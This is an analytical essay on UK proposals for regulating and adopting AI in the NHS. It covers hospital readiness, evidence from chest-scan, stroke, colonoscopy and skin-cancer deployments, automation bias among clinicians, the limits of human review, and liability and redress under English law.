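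When responsibility is shared, each party may assume another is dealing with a problem. In *Aligning vision and reality*, Das-Gupta and Begley (2026) argue that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility, and that sharing it is not a problem in itself. They want explicit duties that do not overlap. Rishi Das-Gupta and Amanda Begley have seen the effects of unclear responsibility in their work at Health Innovation Network South London, which helps NHS organisations adopt new technology.

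But some overlap between the hospital's and the manufacturer's monitoring duties is useful. Suppose a tool that reads chest X-rays starts missing cancers after a hospital replaces its scanner. The hospital knows about the new scanner but sees too few cancers to notice the decline quickly. The manufacturer has data from many hospitals but may not know that one of them has changed its equipment. If only one of the two has to look for problems, the decline may go unnoticed for years. Each needs a duty to monitor the tool and to tell the other what it knows.

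The Commission wants hospitals and manufacturers to settle such details in their contracts. For the X-ray tool, the manufacturer might promise a month's notice of any update, and the hospital might promise to report equipment changes and have a radiologist re-read a sample of the scans the tool had marked as normal. If no radiologist has time to do that, the contract will show who failed but will not make patients any safer. A small hospital may also agree to such terms because it lacks the lawyers to negotiate better ones. Standard national terms would help with that.

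NHS standards already include part of this model. They require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the hospital that introduces it to assess the risks to patients, and each must have a clinical safety officer, a qualified clinician who oversees the work. The Commission's idea of AI readiness goes further because it also covers whether the hospital can do this work well.

According to HTN, the toolkit that hospitals use to assess their own readiness would address particular products and cover both their introduction and their continuing use. Assessing readiness for each product makes sense because a hospital may be ready for a note-taker but not for software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. But self-assessment has the same weakness here as for Class I devices. If a good score brings early access to new products under staged authorisation, an ambitious hospital has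 a reason to overstate its readiness.

Hospitals would also tell each other how they had introduced AI and controlled its risks, and in return could use a collection of emerging practice. Linking access to contribution discourages hospitals from taking advice without giving any. But if the health departments applied the link strictly, they would shut out small hospitals that have nothing to contribute yet and need the advice most. The collection would also be much less useful if hospitals reported only their successes. For example, a clinic about to start eye screening would learn more from the Thai nurses' complaints than from the 97 per cent figure.

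### The chest-scan programme

The best evidence of what delays AI in the NHS comes from a programme that predates the Commission. In 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The tools were meant to help find lung cancer and other chest conditions, or to decide which scans a radiologist should read first.

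Angus Ramsay, Naomi Fulop and colleagues at University College London (UCL) and partner institutions followed the networks as they chose, bought and began to install the tools. They interviewed people involved in the programme, observed meetings and studied documents. They published the results in 2025 as *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England*.

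Signing the contracts took between four and ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, about 18 months after NHS England had expected the contracts to be complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. Ramsay and colleagues found several causes:

- Staff who were choosing a product received large amounts of very technical information, and risked missing important details.
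- Suppliers had to connect the tools to old IT systems that differed from one hospital to the next.
- Clinical staff already had heavy workloads and little time for the project.
- Some staff did not understand the tools or were sceptical of them, and worried about who would be accountable for their results.

National leadership helped, as did sharing expertise within networks and having a dedicated project manager in the hospital. Ramsay and colleagues recommended staff training and suggested a national shortlist of suppliers. They also warned that AI might not relieve pressure on services as simply as policymakers hoped.

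When ministers announced the Commission in September 2025, they said half of hospital trusts were deploying AI thanks to the AI Diagnostic Fund, and Health Tech World's *New Commission aims to help accelerate NHS use of AI* repeated the claim. The 66 trusts in the programme are about half of England's acute trusts, so the figure seems to count every trust that took part. Three months before the announcement, about a third of those trusts had not yet used the tools on a patient.

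The UCL study covers buying and installation, so it cannot show whether patients benefited where the tools did work. In September 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are worth their cost to the NHS, found too little evidence to recommend routine use of AI on chest X-rays of patients whose GPs suspected lung cancer. It called for more research. The NHS was therefore buying some of these tools before NICE could say that they were worth having. The slow start may have harmed patients less than it appears, and sceptical staff had some reason for their doubts.

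### Tools that spread more easily

AI for stroke had a better record. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, specialists can sometimes remove it (thrombectomy), but only some hospitals offer this and the patient has to get there quickly. The software helps doctors at the first hospital recognise suitable patients and share the images with specialists elsewhere.

An Oxford-led study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, used records of more than 450,000 stroke patients in England from 2019 to 2023. At 26 hospitals that took part in an evaluation of Brainomix's e-Stroke, the share of patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3 to 4.6 per cent. At other hospitals it rose from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent. The increase at the evaluation hospitals was 1.3 percentage points larger, or about one extra thrombectomy for every 77 patients.

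The 26 hospitals were not a random sample and were already ahead before they began using the software, so it may not explain the whole result. Some of the comparison hospitals probably had similar products. But the result fits the UCL findings, because stroke services already had regional networks, a national audit and an agreed route for transferring patients between hospitals, and the software made this existing system faster.

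General office software has spread faster still. In a trial the government reported on in October 2025, more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. They reported saving an average of 43 minutes a day, but the real figure may be lower because people are poor judges of how much time they save. Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) links to later news that NHS England is giving the assistant to 505,000 staff, far more people than use any diagnostic tool.

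Copilot needs little installation because it runs inside programs the NHS already uses, and device law does not cover its ordinary office functions. Either fact could explain its spread. Hospitals in the programme for chest tools could choose only products that already met device law, but they were still slow to start using them, so the difficulty of installation probably matters a good deal.

### If regulation is not the bottleneck

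Critics of the Cambridge argument can make a strong case from this evidence. Suppliers could legally sell the chest tools before the programme started. The delays came afterwards, from contracts, computers and busy staff, none of which the MHRA controls. If it approved products twice as fast, radiology departments would still have the same IT teams and queues of patients. In the Royal College of Physicians' survey, too, doctors named poor connections between systems and a lack of trained IT staff more often than a lack of regulation.

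The reforms could make matters worse. Readiness assessments, contract negotiations and performance reports all take time, often from the same staff whose shortage caused the delay. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK's shortage of radiologists at about 30 per cent. Departments with the biggest gaps have the most to gain from AI but the fewest people to introduce it. Sending them more products, with more duties attached, might only add to their unfinished work.

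The critic is right that a hospital able to install two new AI tools a year will install two, whether it has ten to choose from or twenty. But better regulation could affect which two it installs. Suppose ten tools are on sale, and their values to patients are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A hospital that chooses two at random can expect a total value of 11, while one that knows which are best will get 19. A hospital choosing at random would need to install three or four tools to do as well. So for a hospital with few IT staff, good information can be worth more than another engineer.

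A certificate shows that a product has passed, not how it compares with others that passed. Hospitals need those comparisons, including on cost, and making them is more the job of evaluators such as NICE than of the MHRA. Das-Gupta and Begley found little about health economics in the summary of the Commission's call for evidence. They warn that without health economics, the NHS could approve tools that are "technically sound" but bring little value at scale. They propose independent testing centres and shared sets of test data, which would spare each hospital from assessing suppliers' claims alone.

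Regulation could also help with some of the obstacles that the UCL team found, though not equally.

| What slowed the chest programme | Who can do most about it | What better regulation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, highly technical buying | NHS purchasers, perhaps with a national shortlist | Comparable evidence on each product |
| Old and varied IT | Hospitals and those who fund them | Common technical standards |
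| Staff with no time | Hospitals and the Treasury | Very little, and new duties could take up more time |
| Sceptical or worried staff | Hospitals and professional bodies | Public safety records and clearer duties |

The radiologists' complaint about gaps in regulation belongs under scepticism. The UCL team studied the same specialty and mostly found practical obstacles. Both explanations may be right, since a radiologist who doubts a tool is unlikely to give up time to help install it. But even a doctor who trusts a tool can't use it until somebody connects it to the hospital's image archive.

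### Does the reply prove too much?

ai@cam has a reply to the critic, because its claim covers the institutions that deploy AI as well as those that regulate it. It describes the next task as creating the capabilities to "adopt, adapt, monitor, and learn from" the technology. On this reading, the chest programme is evidence for the Cambridge argument. Hospitals had the products and some money, and a third of them still could not start on time because their institutions were too weak.

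The reply works, but it makes the claim less interesting. If a "deploying institution" just means an organisation that can deploy AI, then by definition nobody can deploy AI without one. To avoid this, ai@cam would have to say in advance what such an institution needs and check whether hospitals that lack it fail. The UCL findings suggest some possible requirements, such as a project manager, a regional network that shares expertise, and an IT system that accepts new products. A study that scored all 66 trusts on these before they began and compared their progress afterwards would test the claim properly.

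Money alone is not enough to give hospitals the systems they need. The NHS spent heavily on the National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and was meant to give England's hospitals modern electronic records. Lorenzo, one of the systems that Lawrence and Montgomery criticised, came out of it. The government announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme, and in 2013 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, reported an estimated cost of £9.8 billion. Officials had signed the main contracts centrally and given too little say to the hospitals that would have to use the systems.

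One part of the programme did succeed. By the end of 2007 it had replaced X-ray film with digital images in every acute trust, and chest AI now depends on those images. Digital images were a more standard product than patient records, and radiologists wanted them. The programme's mixed record is good evidence for the precondition claim as it applies to deployment, because plentiful money did not make up for poor attention to local practice.

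None of this evidence is about the regulator. All 66 trusts in the chest programme worked under the same device law, so the law cannot explain why 43 had started using the tools by June 2025 and 23 had not. The MHRA did not cause the National Programme for IT to fail either.

The evidence about deployment makes the precondition claim more plausible, but only the part that nobody in the debate over regulation disputes, which is that hospitals need good IT departments and project managers. Someone who wanted to abolish device law could agree with that, and Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, would have no reason to object. This limits how far the evidence supports ai@cam's conclusion that regulation and innovation are not alternatives.

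Regulation matters here if it can make hospitals better at deploying AI. The rule that they must have a clinical safety officer is an attempt to do this. The MHRA could also restrict a new product to hospitals that meet a standard of readiness, which would give managers a reason to reach that standard. We don't yet know whether such rules make hospitals more capable or just produce completed forms. Health departments could find out by introducing the readiness toolkit in some regions a year before others, then counting how many tools were in regular use in each region and how many patients benefited.

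### Who pays for readiness

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation called the NHS's capacity, skills and systems the "real test", and the BMJ editorial raises a similar doubt about the regulator's own capacity. Dixon was not being gloomy about the technology. In *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, a foreword published in April, Dixon (2026) had warned that it is too easy to "luxuriate in a doom funk" about Britain.

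When ministers accepted the recommendations, the MHRA announced three more years of government funding for AI Airlock. That funding will not pay for connecting a tool to a hospital's records or for a radiologist's time to monitor it.

Other money is available, though the government did not provide it to carry out the recommendations. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes plans to spend £10 billion on technology, digital services and data over three years, which ministers had allocated the year before. Aldane (2026), in *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*, reports that the plans include a major rollout of AI tools to shorten waiting times. The total is close to the cost of the National Programme for IT, without adjusting for inflation. That is about £3.3 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of NHS spending in England, and it has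 to cover much more than AI.

Ministers can also divert money after allocating it. Ara Darzi, a surgeon and former health minister who reviewed the NHS for the government in 2024, found that ministers had moved £4.3 billion out of its capital budgets between 2014 and 2019 to cover day-to-day costs. Decisions like that are one reason the NHS has old computers.

The budget of 28 October 2026 might have been an opportunity to fund the recommendations. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI, and £140 million of investment in British AI firms whose products the NHS will use. The investment goes to suppliers, though the review might lead to money for hospitals later. The government has also pledged £20 million to take AI chest X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029, according to another news item linked by Digital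 Health. Spread across roughly 120 acute trusts, that is about £170,000 each, compared with nearly £320,000 per trust in the first programme. If the money goes only to trusts that missed the first programme, each will get slightly more than the earlier ones did.

Preparing hospitals for AI may not be very expensive. If each of those 120 trusts hired a project manager and a data engineer for AI, for £140,000 a year per trust, this would cost about £17 million a year, or half of one per cent of the annual technology funding. Finding 240 suitable people would probably be harder than finding the money, because hospitals compete for engineers with companies that pay much more.

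National support is also uncertain. Ramsay and colleagues found that national leadership had helped the chest programme, but in March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. It also told the regional boards that plan and pay for local services to halve their running costs. The Commission's proposals need national staff to write the toolkit, run the collection of good practice and advise struggling hospitals. Hospital finance directors will want the roadmap, due by spring 2027, to include budgets as well as dates.

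## Human oversight and accountability

A hospital can have the engineers, contracts and budget that AI needs and still depend on clinicians to check what the software proposes, a safeguard that may not work. In this arrangement, known as a human in the loop, the software flags a shadow on a scan or suggests a dose, and a person must review or approve the suggestion before it affects a patient.

ai@cam's worry is that this review becomes superficial and leaves the person responsible in name only. Suppose a radiologist receives 100 chest X-rays that software has marked as normal. Reading each one properly takes her two minutes, as it did before the hospital bought the software, so if she does that the hospital saves no time. If she gives each one 20 seconds, she saves most of the time but is largely signing off the software's opinion. Her name is on the report either way.

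### From intellectual debt to agentic debt

ai@cam's "agentic debt", which builds up as AI displaces human judgement, adapts an older idea from software. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the future cost of building something in a hurry. In 2019 the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote about "intellectual debt", which people run up when they rely on something that works without knowing why.

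Neil Lawrence took up the idea soon afterwards in *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer* (2020). He told Cambridge engineers that organisations rushing out complex systems incur technical debt when they don't think about how to maintain them, and intellectual debt when they don't think about how to explain them. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, a set of slides from the Cambridge machine learning group ML@CL, extends this to agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending a letter or booking a test, and warns that they act faster than people can review.

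A hospital can have agentic debt without intellectual debt, and vice versa. A simple rule to discharge every patient with a normal blood test is easy to explain, but it removes the doctor's judgement. A doctor may still exercise judgement when using a model that nobody understands, if they treat its output as one piece of evidence among several.

A human check can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. For example, a GP practice might have an AI agent read blood results and book appointments for patients whose results are abnormal. When GPs read every result themselves, they sometimes noticed that a patient's haemoglobin had fallen for three years running, though it was still in the normal range. That check disappears once GPs stop opening normal results.

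ai@cam proposes to protect human judgement through policies, evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do, and leaves the details open. The slides are more concrete. They recommend that every model have an owner and a version number, that the system pause when unsure, and that it record its inputs, outputs and approvals. They also want limits on what an agent can reach and a way to switch it off.

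These measures control the agent, but none of them tests whether the person approving its work is paying attention. Airports test their security staff by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and counting how many the staff catch. A hospital could do the same by slipping old scans with AI suggestions known to be wrong into a radiologist's list. It could then judge how far to rely on her approval by the share of errors she caught.

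### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement should have corrected it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether users are accountable for the result.

The best test of whether training prevents automation bias is a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot for advice. Half the doctors were offered sound advice on every case, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

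Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent. Those given some wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 points less often. The errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average.

Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it measured the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice. Patel, who reported these figures in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, attributed the fall to exposure to AI, but we cannot tell from the trial whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice. The trial suggests that a training course is not enough protection.

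In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians were right 66 per cent of the time without AI and 56 per cent of the time when AI gave them a wrong prediction. When the software withheld low-confidence predictions, their accuracy recovered to 64 per cent. However, clinicians who learned that the software had withheld its prediction missed 18 per cent more diagnoses than clinicians with no AI. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the patient did not have the condition.

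In pathology, where doctors examine tissue, the harm looks smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' judgements before and after seeing AI advice, and reported a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common but seemed to make the mistakes worse. AI still generally improved the pathologists' performance.

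*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial, covering 5,264 readings with AI help. Pathologists moved from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 of them. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those. They had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, so they switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one only 12 times.

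The difference between 12 harmful changes in 5,264 readings and a 14-point fall in accuracy comes largely from how often the AI is wrong. The researchers in Pakistan put errors into half of one group's cases, while the lung model made errors in about 2 per cent. Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but they exaggerate how much harm a good tool would do.

Junior doctors can benefit most from AI but are also the most vulnerable to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from AI helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced rated 80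 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that having software explain its suggestions is not a reliable remedy and can increase trust in wrong suggestions. A 2025 white paper from the University of York and the MPS Foundation proposed that, for now, AI should give clinicians information instead of recommendations. For example, a tool might outline an area of an X-ray without indicating whether it is cancer, leaving the radiologist to decide. Withholding the recommendation would also lose some of the benefit when the tool is right.

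### After the software is switched off

Doctors who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres used the AI for only some procedures, so the team could see how the doctors performed without it.

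Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4 per cent of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. That would be a worrying loss in such a short time.

Loss of skill may not explain the whole fall in detection. The centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more hurried. Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so those who had a procedure without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was also lower than before the centres introduced it, which suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

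Even if the whole fall came from lost skill, AI could still be worthwhile. A 2024 analysis of 44 randomised trials found that using AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If AI raises the rate by eight points when it is on, and lost skill lowers it by six when AI is off, patients gain overall as long as doctors use AI in more than 6/14, or about 43 per cent, of procedures. A hospital that used it nearly every time would gain most of the eight points, but its detection rate would fall six points below the original level whenever the system failed.

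The Polish study comes closest to measuring agentic debt. Any hospital could repeat it cheaply by having doctors do some of their work without AI each month and tracking the results. Working without AI would also help the doctors stay in practice.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

In several trials, doctors working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, contrary to an assumption behind the case for a human in the loop. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a chatbot. Those with it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the chatbot alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

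Better-designed collaboration has since helped doctors more. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with a system that combined their opinion with the AI's and showed where the two disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when it went second and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Its five-point lead over the best clinician result could be due to chance, but *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises these trials, finds that adding a clinician does not automatically improve results.

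The lung trial suggests a larger problem with human review. Pathologists using the model reached the right diagnosis in 4,804 of 5,264 readings (91 per cent), although the model's own suggestions were right in 98 per cent.

| | Model right (5,144 readings) | Model wrong (120 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist with AI right | At least 4,777 | At most 27 |
| Pathologist with AI wrong | At most 367 | At least 93 |

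The pathologists corrected at most 27 of the model's errors, or 22.5 per cent, and rejected up to 367 of its right answers, or 7.1 per cent. Write *e* for the share of cases that a model gets wrong. If reviewers always behaved like these, their review would reduce errors only when

0.225 × *e* > 0.071 × (1 − *e*),

which is true when *e* is more than about 24 per cent. For a model as accurate as this one, human review added 340 errors.

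This calculation is not enough to decide what a hospital should do. A trial uses slides with a known answer and a fixed set of questions, while a working pathologist also sees rare tumours, badly prepared slides and notes that belong to another patient. A person may be needed most in those cases, which such a trial is least likely to include. The pathologists would also have done better if they had trusted the model more, but a doctor who accepts everything an excellent model suggests in order to get its full benefit is no longer checking its suggestions.

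Trials in real patients provide evidence that hospitals can safely reduce human checking, though not that they can drop it. In Sweden, researchers randomised more than 105,000 women either to have two radiologists read their mammograms, as usual, or to have AI choose whether each scan needed one reader or two. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were discovered between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the AI group did at least as well. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group, but at least one still looked at every scan.

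### Skin cancer checks without a dermatologist

The NHS has already gone further with skin cancer. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of a mole or other mark and can identify it as harmless without a dermatologist looking at it. Most people whom GPs refer urgently for suspected skin cancer do not have it, so a tool that safely rules it out for many of them would free a lot of appointments.

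In 2025 NICE said the NHS could use DERM for three years while collecting more evidence. It thought the tool could reduce dermatologists' workload, but found little evidence on people with black or brown skin.

Skin Analytics advertises that when DERM rules out melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Even a poor test could score highly on this measure, because melanoma is rare even among urgent referrals. If two in every 100 patients had melanoma, a clinic that ruled it out for everyone without examining them would be right 98 per cent of the time. It is more useful to compare the share of melanomas that DERM catches with the share that dermatologists catch from the same photographs.

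Requiring a dermatologist to check every result could lead to deaths as well as cost money. Suppose the software clears 1,000 patients, two of whom have cancer, and a dermatologist who checked all 1,000 would catch one of the two. At three minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours. In that time she could see 200 people from the waiting list at 15 minutes each. If one in 100 of them had an undiagnosed cancer, she would find two. On these invented figures, the checks do more harm than good, provided the hospital would otherwise use the time to see more patients.

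There are still good reasons for caution, because a blind spot in software harms patients everywhere the software is used, not just one dermatologist's patients. If nobody checks the cleared cases, mistakes go unnoticed until some of those patients come back with advanced cancer. A dermatologist could re-read a random 5 per cent of cleared cases, which in the example would take two and a half hours instead of the 50 needed to re-read them all. She would miss most individual errors but would have a chance of noticing a pattern.

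A government commission has suggested that oversight of autonomous AI should "mirror" how the health system assesses professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. This makes sense for deciding how much freedom a system should have, since junior doctors start under supervision and gain independence as they show they are competent. The comparison works less well for discipline, because a doctor can lose her licence and reputation, whereas software has no career or conscience.

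### Who decides and who answers

ai@cam writes that "accountability cannot be automated." Whether this is an argument against autonomous AI depends on the distinction between making a decision and being accountable for it. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without a doctor's approval, because the patient might die waiting for it. The device makes the decision, but the manufacturer is accountable for its design, and the cardiologist for choosing it and setting it up.

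Under English law, an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed this in the summer of 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The taskforce is a group of senior lawyers under the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reproduces the statement's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect.

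Accountability cannot be automated, as ai@cam argues, but a hospital can automate a decision and still be accountable for it. The principle therefore does not support ai@cam's further claim that an AI-enabled NHS "should not mean machines making more decisions". That claim needs a separate argument about which decisions people make better than machines.

ai@cam also says that someone needs to keep meaningful authority, which is a stronger demand than having someone to sue. A person can have such authority over a whole service without approving each result. In a skin clinic, a named dermatologist might choose how cautious the software should be, read the results of the random checks and have the power to stop it that afternoon. She would arguably have more control than a colleague who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. The public's wish for human oversight might still count against this arrangement,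 since many patients want a person to look at their own case.

The worst arrangement is the one ai@cam describes, in which the software in effect decides and a doctor takes the blame. A hospital can avoid it by giving the doctor enough time and information to decide for herself, or by letting the software decide and accepting responsibility for the result. The second option is fair only if patients can get compensation when it goes wrong.

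### Doctors' fear of blame

According to the National AI Commission's minutes, members agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI in health care. Doctors' organisations have pressed the point hardest. Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing blame.

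Medical Protection gives the hypothetical example of a GP who uses AI to set a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The software wrongly recommends a higher dose, the GP follows it, and a week later the patient is in intensive care with internal bleeding. In another example, a radiologist is reassured by software that finds nothing wrong with a chest X-ray, and misses a lung cancer. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share the liability in both cases, but under present law the doctor could bear all of it.

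Doctors may also risk liability if they ignore AI. The Taskforce thinks a court could find a radiologist negligent for declining to use a system that is good at finding tumours. But Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the ordinary test for negligence still applies. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A doctor with a sensible, recorded reason for disagreeing with the software should usually pass this test.

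The financial risk to NHS doctors is smaller than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says its schemes cover care involving AI, even if staff use a tool in ways their employer has not approved. It expects patients to sue NHS organisations far more often than they sue developers. If the GP in the warfarin example was treating an NHS patient in England, public money would probably cover the claim. Doctors in private practice must arrange their own cover. Medical Protection, which provides such cover, would save money if developers paid more.

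Doctors still have reasons to worry. A claim can take years, and a serious mistake can lead to an investigation by the General Medical Council, which can end a doctor's career. NHS Resolution says that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. Under that advice, the radiologist with 100 X-rays and 20 seconds for each is responsible for checking every result but doesn't have enough time to do so.

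### Gaps in the law on defective products

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, a rule known as strict liability. The Act was written for physical goods, and standalone software does not clearly fit its definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the same algorithm as part of a device or as separate software.

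| What went wrong | The patient's likeliest claim | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed advice that she should have questioned | Negligence, usually against the NHS body | Proving that proper care would have prevented the harm |
| The doctor reasonably followed wrong advice | Perhaps against the hospital | The doctor was not negligent, and no court has settled whether the hospital is still liable |
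| AI inside a scanner was defective | Product liability, against the manufacturer | Proving the defect |
| Separate software was defective | Perhaps negligence, against the developer | The software may not count as a product |

The second row matters most when a good AI tool is used carefully. Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on the tool breached no duty, so the claim fails. But hospitals also have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they keep even when they give the work to others. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing its use. That would close much of the gap for hospital patients. The Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, but they will probably take it into account.

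Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, as the European Union has done. The EU's new directive covers software and lets courts presume a defect where the technology makes one too hard to prove. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. After that, a patient in Belfast could have a claim against a developer that a patient harmed by the same software in Liverpool would not have.

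Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, welcomed the Commission's report for recognising the liability sink. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reported that she nevertheless found it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. The omission is understandable, since the MHRA does not control that law and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was already reviewing it. But the commissioners made recommendations on many other matters outside the MHRA's control, and they had called unclear liability a significant obstacle.

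The Law Commission has since moved in the direction that Medical Protection wants. Its *Product liability* consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products however the buyer receives them. It would also let courts presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The Law Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law, so patients and doctors will probably wait until 2028 at the earliest for any change.

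Medical Protection argues that the change would increase the use of AI, because doctors would trust tools more if they knew where liability lay. This is plausible, but Medical Protection gives no figures. Strict liability would also raise developers' costs, which would affect small companies most. Rogers's study of American devices suggests that the threat of lawsuits may do little to discipline a company that could go bankrupt instead of paying. A patient gains little from the right to sue a company with no money, so a new law would work better if developers also had to carry insurance. NHS Resolution already advises hospitals to require such insurance in their contracts.

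### Redress when nobody was careless

The Commission's redress proposal, as quoted by HTN, covers care that falls below what is "reasonably expected". Read literally, this excludes any patient whose doctor and hospital behaved reasonably, not just those in a staged launch. The proposal also does not specify who would pay.

Britain already compensates some people without asking who was at fault. The Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme pays £120,000 to people whom a vaccine has severely disabled, partly because vaccination also benefits everyone else. The same reasoning could apply to patients whose cases help the NHS learn whether a new AI tool is safe.

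A compensation scheme would still have to decide whether the AI caused the harm. A patient whose tumour the software missed might have died anyway, and the version that missed it may have been replaced by the time anyone investigates. NHS Resolution tells hospitals to record which version of each tool they used and why clinicians followed or overrode it. Without those records, neither a court nor the scheme could establish what result the software had given the doctor.
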